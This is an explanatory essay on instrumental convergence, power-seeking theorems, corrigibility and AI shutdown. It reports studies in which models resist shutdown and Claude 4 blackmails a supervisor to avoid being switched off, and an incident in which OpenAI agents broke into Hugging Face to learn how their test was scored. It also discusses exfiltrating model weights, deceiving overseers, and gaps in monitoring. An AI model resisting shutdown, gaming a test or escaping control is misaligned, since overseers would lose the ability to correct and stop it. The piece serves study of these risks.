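This argument needs only the claim that an AI that learns from human culture tends to pick up some human judgments about which goals are worthwhile, which is weaker than claiming that objective moral truths exist. But a model trained to predict human writing has to learn what misers and fanatics want as well as what their critics think of them. Later training can also teach it to cheat for a higher score, whatever it has learned from human writing. Learning from human culture probably makes a literal obsession with paperclips less likely, but it offers less protection against an obsession with scores, money or winning, which many people have too.

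*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists other ways intelligence and goals might be linked. Nearly all developers want an AI compatible with human life, and if such an AI is about as easy to build as any other, most will build one. It may also be very hard to model social behaviour without some real sense of social responsibility. The post claims only that arguments about which minds are possible can't rule these links out, not that any of them is likely.

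The post mainly criticises people for moving from "an intelligent AI could have a terrible goal" to "it probably will", or even to "intelligence and goals have nothing to do with each other". The name "orthogonality thesis" may encourage this, since some readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small online poll, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. The confusion matters because someone who thinks a superintelligence's goal is effectively random will also think it almost certain to be a bad one. In his own paper, Bostrom expected simple goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, to be easier to build into an AI than human values, so he didn't treat goals as random.

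The orthogonality thesis means we can't count on a superintelligence to become good just by being clever, but it doesn't make a bad goal likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats the thesis as only one of the premises needed to argue from power-seeking to catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that training tends to produce strange and unintended goals, but they present this as a separate claim, which needs its own evidence. Arbital adds that the thesis also allows a superintelligence to be kind, since greater intelligence wouldn't by itself make an AI selfish.

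## Why would it seek resources or improve itself?

An AI would seek resources and improve itself because money, materials, computing power and skill help with almost any goal. It could therefore seek all of them without being greedy or ambitious. How much it would seek, and what it would do to people to get it, is much harder to predict.

### Ambition without ancestors

Greed and ambition in people look like products of evolution. People who stored food in good years were more likely to survive bad ones, and people with status found mates more easily. A machine has no such history, so it seems odd to expect it to want wealth or power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker among critics who may be right that worries about power-hungry AI come from treating machines like people.

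Steve Omohundro gave the standard answer in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes his opening example, a robot whose only job is to play chess. Omohundro expected that, without special precautions, it would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". It would do this without being programmed to, because a robot with more computing power wins more games. Unlike today's chess programs, the robot would have to know a good deal about the world beyond the board.

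In a 2012 paper, Bostrom sorted these instrumental goals into five kinds: survival, keeping the same final goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources. All five would be useful to a paperclip maximiser, and also to an AI trying to cure cancer. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the planet and everyone on it into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture.

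*Instrumental convergence*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, adds that the overlap should grow as agents become more capable. Two very strong chess programs are more likely to solve a problem the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks can lead them to different moves.

### When self-improvement pays

Suppose a paperclip AI makes 1,000 paperclips a day. It could stop work for ten days to improve its own software, and then make 1,200 a day. Over 100 days, it would make 90 × 1,200 = 108,000 paperclips with the break and 100,000 without it. Over 30 days, it would make 24,000 with the break and 30,000 without it. Taking the break makes sense only if the AI expects to keep running for more than 60 days.

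Vanity plays no part in this calculation, but time does. An agent whose task ends this afternoon has little reason to spend the morning improving itself, while a paperclip maximiser, whose goal never ends, has a great deal. (Whether an AI could keep improving itself, and how far this would take it, is a separate matter.)

Information is useful in a similar way. Suppose the AI must buy from one of two steel suppliers. One sells enough steel for 2,000 paperclips and the other enough for 1,000, but the AI doesn't know which is which. If it guesses, it can expect to make 1,500 on average. If it finds out first, it can make 2,000, so the answer is worth up to 500 paperclips to it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney connects this to the mathematician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, since the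 agent can always ignore it. Tarsney treats some kinds of self-improvement as a way to get more information out of the evidence an agent already has.

### A fork with a hub

A simple example shows why having more options is useful for many different goals. An agent stands at a fork. The left road leads only to outcome A. The right road leads to a hub, from which the agent can go on to B, C or D.

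We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw a value for each outcome at random, independently and from the same continuous distribution, which makes the probability of a tie zero. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the best. Three of them are reached through the hub, so the probability that the best one is among them is 3/4. If the hub leads to n outcomes and there is still one outcome elsewhere, the probability is n/(n + 1), or 99 per cent when n is 99.

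The agent turns left one time in four. It usually turns right because its goal is usually there, not because it values hubs in themselves.

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's position, R(s) is the reward for being there, and V*(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from then on if it acts as well as possible. E is the average over possible goals. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so a higher γ means the agent gives more weight to the future. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current position, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average reward per step.

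If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power of A is 1/2, which is the average of a single draw. The power of the hub is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (This matches the earlier probability only because the values are spread evenly.)

### What the theorems prove

The theorems start with any reward function, which gives every state of the world a number, and consider all the ways of reassigning those numbers to different states, so they don't depend on random draws. Suppose an agent values A at 4 and B, C and D at 3, 2 and 1, so it turns left. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four outcomes. A gets the 4 in 6 of them, and an outcome beyond the hub gets it in the other 18. The agent would therefore turn right under most reshuffled versions of its goal, even though it turns left under the original.

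Turner and colleagues also define "most" this way. An action is optimal for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its reshuffled versions favour that action as favour the alternative.

One of their main results covers an agent that must choose between two actions, such as turning left or right. It needs two conditions:

1. The options on the right include a copy of the options on the left. In other words, swapping the labels of some pairs of states would turn everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right.
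2. The agent can get to the states on either side only by making that turn.

If both hold, turning right is optimal for most reward functions, however much or little the agent cares about the future.

Few realistic environments are so symmetrical. Another theorem needs less symmetry, but it applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. These agents tend to avoid getting stuck in any one state for ever if they could settle in others instead. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost gets a single "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of lasting situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring. Researchers often model shutdown as this kind of dead end.

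Both results assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it acts optimally. Real agents see only part of the world, and training rarely makes them optimal. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to such agents, but they warn that they haven't proved that a superintelligence would seek power. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

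Even inside the model, more power isn't always the better choice. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can go to a place from which it can reach three outcomes, or go more directly to a place from which it can reach only two of them. With evenly spread values, the first place has a power of 3/4 and the second has a power of 2/3. But there is a 2/3 probability that the best outcome is one of the two the agent can reach more directly, and in that case going through the more powerful place only takes longer.

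### Nobody trains an AI by drawing lots

The obvious objection is that companies don't pick an AI's goals at random. The philosopher David Thorstad makes it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that we learn very little about how an actual agent will behave from how it would behave if the values it places on outcomes were reshuffled. In his example, he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of reshuffling the numbers would make him a criminal, but he is no more likely to commit a crime.

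Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but suspect that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage some harmful power-seeking. Later work by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) considers only goals consistent with how an agent behaved in training, rather than random ones, and argues that an agent with such a goal is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark points out that this is a formal argument, not an experiment, and that it assumes the agent has learned a goal of this kind. The disagreement is therefore about how far training determines an agent's goals. Counting the possible goals is informative if good behaviour in training leaves many of them open, but much less so if it leaves only a few that are mostly decent.

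Another problem is how to count outcomes. In the fork, suppose that B, C and D are the same pile of paperclips in red, blue and green boxes, and that the agent doesn't care about colour. There are then only two distinct outcomes, and the chance that the best one lies to the right falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The 3/4 figure depended on the outcomes' values being independent.

Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which an agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. He argues that if agents are drawn to wherever there are more states, most of them should enter Dreamland, and engineers would have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would instead recognise that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what they would do.

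I think the argument about resources holds up better against this objection than the theorems do. More steel or money raises an agent's chance of success at many quite different things, which was Omohundro's and Bostrom's original point. It doesn't just add near-copies of options the agent already had.

### Would you rob a bank?

Wanting more options is also a long way from wanting to overthrow humanity. Thorstad separates three claims that the phrase "instrumental convergence" tends to run together:

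1. Some things, such as money, would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. Many are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The case for extinction risk needs the last claim, but most of the arguments support only the weaker ones. Thorstad wants money because it would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone arguing that the usefulness of power would lead an AI to cause a catastrophe has to show that the AI would care very little about such things, or would care about something else so much that they hardly counted.

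A defender can reply that misaligned AIs are exactly the ones without these scruples. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly a threat. He also discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI that has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the crude version of the story, but it only shows how the model answers, and other models have broken rules they plainly understood.

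Thorstad concludes that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes the version that the risk argument depends on. He doesn't claim to have shown that this version is false.

One agent can gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power to get what it wants depends on the others being unable to stop it. A paperclip maximiser would be in this kind of conflict with people living on top of iron ore it wanted to use.

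Training could also produce something like greed by turning a means into an end. In a 2022 experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. This was a very simple system, and Thorstad doubts that a model with a broad knowledge of the world would make the same mistake. But such knowledge may not prevent it, since people who know what money is for sometimes keep accumulating it when they no longer have a use for it.

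### A bias towards having choices

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined what follows if an agent's desires are random. He found that this makes some choices more likely but guarantees none. As Clark reports, Gallow's agents lean towards keeping their present desires and towards "choices which afford more choices later on". They don't lean towards survival, and Gallow concludes that we shouldn't give better than even odds that such an agent will choose to promote its own survival.

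An agent with truly random desires might as easily want a world without itself as a world with itself. This is surprising, because writers so often use survival as the clearest example of an instrumental goal. A paperclip maximiser does have a reason to survive, because its goal requires somebody to keep making paperclips. So concluding that an agent would try to survive requires knowing something about its goal.

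Gallow also doubts that disempowering people would keep an agent's options open, since it might leave the agent fewer others to interact with. An AI that got rid of people could no longer trade with them, teach them or play chess against them, though that wouldn't matter to an AI that wanted only paperclips.

A mere bias towards seeking power could still matter a great deal. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But that figure would apply to an agent with random desires, and nobody knows how closely real agents will resemble one.

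### When power is within reach

Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that agents seek power by default, but that it often won't help us predict what they will do. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries, or gambles over outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If that position offers room for improvement in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even accept a small risk to get there.

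These results assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney is himself sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently capable AI must be one.

Real choices are rarely so clear-cut, because most of them open some doors and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A "veto" lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves the other nine at 1/12 each. Which gives the agent more power? Adapting an example from Tarsney's proof, we can compare an agent that is easy to please with one that isn't:

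| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent chooses the veto, and the other agent chooses the boost. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents will choose unless we know more about their goals.

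The difficulty shrinks for an agent that could get *near-absolute power*, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. The hard-to-please agent would much prefer this to either the veto or the boost. The easily pleased agent would gain nothing from it, because the veto already guarantees it an outcome worth 1. So even if we know little about what a future AI wants, we can predict that it will probably be tempted by such power if it has a good chance of gaining it, unless it already expects to do very well without it. Tarsney expects the thesis to be much less informative about AIs in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it is risky.

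An agent's temptation to seize power also depends on what it would give up. Suppose it scores the world from 0 to 1 and expects 0.9 if it cooperates with people. If a bid for power would bring it 1 on success and 0 on failure, it should make the bid only if it thinks the chance of success is above 90 per cent. A paperclip maximiser would accept far worse odds. If it expects a billion paperclips from cooperating and a billion billion from taking over, a chance of just over one in a billion is enough. This is one reason the thought experiment uses a goal with no upper limit, and why an AI with modest wants, or one that already likes how things are going, would be much safer.

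An AI might also dislike seeking power, as many people do. Tarsney notes that because such an aversion is possible, we can't be certain that any given agent would seek power. If we knew nothing about an AI's preferences, a special liking for power would be just as likely as an aversion, so the two possibilities might cancel out. But developers know something about an AI's preferences, and they can try to train it to dislike seeking power.

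### Testing language models

Language models may not have had much reason to seek power so far. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that instrumental convergence doesn't apply while a model is learning to predict text, because the model is only learning to imitate. This is likely to change, according to the post, as developers use reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards models for getting results.

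*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by Yufei He and colleagues, examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one task, a model helping to organise a climate conference learns that some influential sceptics plan to attend. The model must say what it would do, including any steps that people might not immediately notice. Another language model then judges the answer.

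Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used these tasks to follow a single model through its training. They chose OLMo-3-7B-Think because its developers have released *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally from reinforcement learning in which a program checked its results, for instance in mathematics and coding. The researchers gave all 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental goals, and an answer counted as showing them if it scored at least 0.5.

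| Checkpoint | Answers counted, out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The rate rose early on and then fell to less than half its starting value. Between the table's first and last checkpoints, 13 tasks stopped producing a counted answer and 3 started. The paper's abstract and main text give different p-values for this fall, but all are between 0.009 and 0.03, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, though the researchers tested that model only at the start and end of its training.

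Reinforcement learning therefore didn't produce the steady increase in this behaviour that we might expect from a simple reading of instrumental convergence. Alparslan and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a model has little to gain from gathering resources or deceiving anyone when a program checks its sums and code. The result is weaker evidence about training on long projects, where extra money or computing power might help.

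The evidence for the early peak is weaker than the evidence for the later fall. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the same answers as GPT-4o. At step 200 the two agreed on only 55 per cent of them, barely more than if they had judged independently. They agreed on 88 per cent of the final model's answers, but GPT-4o counted so few of those that a judge that counted none would have agreed with it just as often.

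### Saying and doing

Even perfect judges would assess only what a model writes. Its answers can show that it is able to come up with a power-seeking plan and will write it down, but not that it would carry out the plan if it had the means. The climate prompt also comes close to asking for something underhand, so a model that suggests it may just be giving the answer the user seems to want.

A clean answer is no easier to interpret. Alparslan and colleagues note that a falling rate could mean that a model is less inclined to deceive, or only that it is less likely to express such thoughts. This problem is especially awkward for the tasks about strategically appearing aligned, because a model that did this well would give the judge nothing to count. The benchmark also has no group of tasks about a model earning money or improving itself, so it covers only part of what Omohundro and Bostrom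 had in mind.

We learn more by giving an agent real tools and watching what it does. OpenAI did this by accident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how their test was scored. The break-in is a clear example of an instrumental goal leading to real harm, but the agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain power in general.

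## Why could we not just switch it off?

For now, we can usually switch an AI off. A company can stop one on its own computers by cutting the power, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026. The worry is that a more capable AI might have a reason to stay on and find a way to do so, or that people might leave it running for too long.

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people controlling intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Experts still disagree about whether this would work. In Field's survey, 35 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly. On the survey's five-point scale of agreement, academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71 and the handful of AI safety researchers 1.29. The statement said "always", so some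 of those who disagreed may think that a switch would nearly always work.

### Fetching the coffee

Stuart Russell argues that a machine with no inborn fear of death could still resist being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He is answering critics who have concluded that an AI would resist only if somebody programmed it to. Suppose a robot's only goal is to bring coffee, and there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will turn it off on the way. If it can disable its switch without making its task harder, doing so raises its chance of success from 95 to 100 per cent, so it disables the switch. It would do the same if its only goal were to cure cancer.

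In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell expected a machine with "more or less any definite objective" to resist being switched off. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer quotes the passage in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026). "More or less" leaves room for exceptions. A robot that also cared about its owner's wishes might leave the switch alone, and so might one that would need ten minutes to disable it, because the coffee would go cold in that time. Researchers have therefore tried to design an AI that has no reason to resist.

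### A robot that isn't sure what people want

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues start with a robot that tries to do what a human wants but isn't certain what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. It can switch itself off. Or it can *defer*, which means telling her its plan and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off.

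Suppose a robot's action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to its operator, and she knows which. If the robot acts at once, the average value is (10 − 8)/2 = 1, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to her, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −8, so the average value is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch working and letting her decide, because her decision gives it information it lacks.

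People make mistakes, though. If the human errs 10 per cent of the time, she allows nine good actions in ten and one bad action in ten. Deferring is then worth (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 8)/2 = 4.1, still much better than acting at once. But a robot that is certain of +10 has no reason to defer, because it gets 10 by acting and only 9 by deferring to a human who would wrongly stop it one time in ten. With these figures, the robot stops deferring once it is more than about 88 per cent sure that the action is good.

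Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the robot's incentive to defer as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the value of the action to the human, π(U) is the probability that she allows it, and E is the average over what the robot thinks U might be. The first term is the value the robot expects from deferring, and the second is the value it expects from the better of its other two options, acting at once or switching itself off. In the example, Δ is 4 with the human who never errs and 3.1 with the one who sometimes does. It is −1 for the robot that is certain.

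A well-designed robot may sometimes refuse to let a person switch it off. A driverless car taking a toddler to nursery, for example, shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a superintelligence that was confident it knew what people wanted might treat all of us like the toddler and not let us switch it off.

Designers can't avoid this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what anybody wants is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, as uncertainty grows, the robot's usefulness falls more steeply when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot could learn what she wanted another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

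The result also assumes that the robot is already trying to serve the human, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem. A paperclip maximiser would learn nothing useful about its goal from her decision, because her opinion doesn't change the number of paperclips. An AI's uncertainty may not help either if its designers have described the goal badly. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues imagine an AI whose goal is to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction. It may not know whether opiates or stimulants would work better, but it would still resist being turned off by people who didn't want to be drugged.

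### Why corrigibility is hard to build in

*Corrigibility* is an AI's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. For Soares and colleagues, a corrigible AI also doesn't deceive its programmers, and it repairs its safety measures when they break, or at least reports the fault. It makes sure that any AIs it builds are corrigible too.

It is easy to program a simple machine to stop when somebody presses a button. The trouble starts when an agent is capable enough to influence whether anyone presses it. Suppose an agent expects 100 points if it carries on working, and there is an even chance that people will press the button. The agent can prevent most presses by deceiving people, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent, or it can provoke people into pressing, which raises the chance to 90 per cent. Either trick takes effort that lowers its score for working to 95. What it does depends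 on how many points its designers give it for shutting down when asked:

| Points for shutting down | Expected score if it does neither | If it prevents presses | If it provokes presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

If the agent gets no reward for shutting down, it deceives people to stay on. If the reward is 200, it tries to get itself switched off, and it might deliberately do something harmful to persuade people to do so. It leaves the shutdown button alone only when staying on and shutting down are worth about the same to it. The figures are invented, but Soares and colleagues prove the general result.

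This balance is hard to keep. If the agent gets lucky and now expects 1,000 points from its work, it again has a reason to prevent shutdown. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method, based on work by Stuart Armstrong, that keeps adjusting the reward. Whenever people shut the agent down, it gets the score it could have expected if they hadn't.

They found two faults. One is that the agent has no reason to shut down well, because the adjustment makes up for anything it would lose by shutting down badly. If it is writing software for building machinery, for example, it won't try to make the machines stop too when somebody presses the button.

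The other fault is that the agent can gain by controlling when its button is pressed. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can build an arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The adjustment gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. Building the arm doubles the agent's expected score without changing the odds of heads. An agent like this might arrange its own shutdown whenever things went badly, or take away people's ability to shut it down when things went well.

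Designers could penalise an agent for each kind of deception they can think of. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread. The agent would still have a reason to deceive people, and would look for ways to do so that the penalties didn't cover.

None of this proves that corrigibility is impossible. Soares and colleagues studied a small mathematical model, and they suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility functions. Thornley had argued that no theorem forces capable agents to maximise expected utility. But he later proved in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when this means giving up something else they value.

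Several proposals have followed. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims to make almost all of the 2015 requirements compatible with any goal. Another group, working with Thornley, trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds without preferring longer runs to shorter ones, so that they would have no reason to prolong their operation. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this makes them less useful. When such an agent can extend its run and collect far more coins, it does so only about half the time.

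Conitzer explores the more unusual idea of making shutdown the AI's main goal and helping people its second choice. An AI too weak to reach its off switch would help people instead, while one strong enough to be dangerous would break out of a deliberately weak enclosure and press the switch. Conitzer acknowledges that such an AI might make major changes in the world to make sure its shutdown plan worked, and that its owners might restart it in a stronger enclosure.

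### The maths problems

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether existing models would let themselves be shut down. According to Thorstad, they gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

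At that stage, nobody had told the models to accept a shutdown, so they may just have been trying to finish the job. When the researchers told them to comply, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When they explained that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its task, its rate fell to 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent when they told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

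Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports how often the model complied at once, in 1,000 runs of each version:

| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
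| Instruction that shutdown matters more than the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the message comes after the task | 100% |

The 7 per cent isn't comparable with Palisade's rates, because Google's team counted any delay as a failure, even if the model only tried to hand in its answers early. With the clearer instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, never tried to avoid shutdown in more than 500 runs. The team concluded that the resistance came from unclear instructions about a conflict between two tasks, not from a drive to survive.

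It cautioned that resistance might return in a slightly different test, and that the models may have realised that nothing was at stake. In a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply at once with the original instructions, its chain of thought raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

Google's explanation counts against a survival instinct, but Russell's argument does not depend on one. A model that avoids shutdown because it still has problems to solve is behaving like the coffee robot, and the title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper also attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks. Google's more reassuring result is that these models put a clear order to shut down ahead of the task. A commenter on the post objected that nobody can write such an order in advance for every harmful action an AI might find useful.

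A test that Anthropic reported in 2025 is harder to explain as confusion about priorities. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails which implied that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. But the emails supplied both the threat of shutdown and the secret, and one invented story is little evidence of how often a model would do this in a real office.

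### Would it refuse when catastrophe threatened?

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He asks whether this tells us what would happen if an AI were about to cause an existential catastrophe and people asked it to stop. The extinction argument depends on that case, and he thinks neither theory nor experiment has yet shown that shutdown would fail there.

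He gives four reasons for not relying on Schlatter and colleagues' results. The models weren't about to hurt anyone, and the study used a single kind of task. Once the models had instructions to comply, nearly all the resistance came from Grok 4. Google's team eliminated the resistance in the models it tested by making the instructions clearer.

Thorstad's objection to the theory starts with his dog. On a walk, the dog picks up something disgusting and wants to eat it, but drops it when Thorstad tells him to. The dog's preference changes once he has been given an order. Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorem describes only the kind of preference the dog had before the order. It covers an agent deciding whether it would do better switched on or off, before anybody has asked it to stop.

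A request to shut down could change the agent's decision in two ways. If the request is urgent, it is evidence that something terrible may happen otherwise, the reasoning behind the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike disobeying them, whatever the consequences. Thorstad grants that training may not produce an AI that always does what we want. But his dog sometimes disobeys him too and will not eat him, and he thinks a sometimes disobedient AI is likewise very different from one that would ignore an emphatic warning and end the world.

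This is persuasive if the AI cares about people at least a little. A paperclip maximiser would learn from an urgent request only that people were about to shut it down. Thorstad recognises that his opponents could assume an AI with so little concern for people, but says they would have to defend that assumption. The argument about the switch therefore depends heavily on the earlier one about what goals training produces.

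Experiments may not settle whether shutdown would work, because researchers can't endanger the world to see whether a model will stop, and a capable model may recognise a simulation. Thorstad has shown that the argument that shutdown would fail is incomplete, but not that shutdown would work.

### More than one plug

Even an AI with a strong reason to resist being switched off might not be able to. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this in *Can we just pull the plug?*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Turning off your phone doesn't stop a chatbot, because the model runs in a company's data centre. The model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, which can run on any computers that are powerful enough, so switching off one copy leaves any others running.

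Some people who worry about extinction from AI expect a superhuman AI to behave well until it has a copy somewhere its makers can't reach. It might get a copy into a hostile state's data centre, or work out how to run smaller versions of itself on stolen computers. By the time anybody noticed, turning off the original would not stop the copies.

This plan has many parts, and any of them could fail. The AI would have to get its weights out unnoticed, find enough computing power, and keep running while people searched for it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would know both its own weak points and ours better than we do, so the argument is strongest for an AI far beyond human ability and much weaker for one only slightly better than its makers.

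People who work on emergency controls make a similar distinction between stopping one system and stopping all of them. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, said that stopping one system is probably trivial because "you literally unplug a cable". He called doing it on a global scale almost impossible, but thought local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident seen so far. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, similarly warned in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that some AI may run on computers outside American jurisdiction or with no human in charge.

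Controls inside the chips could reach further. Mark Nitzberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every chip in a data centre might need a regular signal from the authorities to keep working. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar mechanism that would stop a chip from running without a valid licence. But it said existing versions would need better protection against tampering, and countries would have to agree to put the mechanism in all the most advanced chips.

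Unplugging an AI also doesn't undo what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* (2026) points out that if an agent has told a bank to make a payment, stopping the agent may not stop the payment. Tasks it had given to other agents might also continue. The article cites British government guidance from August 2026, which recommends that emergency controls also be able to cut an agent's links to networks and to the computers running its model.

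### What companies had built by late 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI changed how it responds to dangerous behaviour. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the new system. An AI monitor reads the agents' chains of thought and alerts staff when an agent seems to be acting dangerously. Staff have to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

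OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But according to its technical report, the company did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for an attack that had ended a week earlier. Nobody could have switched the agents off during the attack, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop.

The new system also depends on models writing down what they intend to do. An AI that was hiding its plans might not do this, and monitors miss a lot even when an AI isn't hiding anything. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught 8 attacks every time, 12 only sometimes, and 20 never. The attacks were specially designed, so these figures don't measure how often it would catch ordinary misbehaviour. METR spent three weeks attacking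 Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

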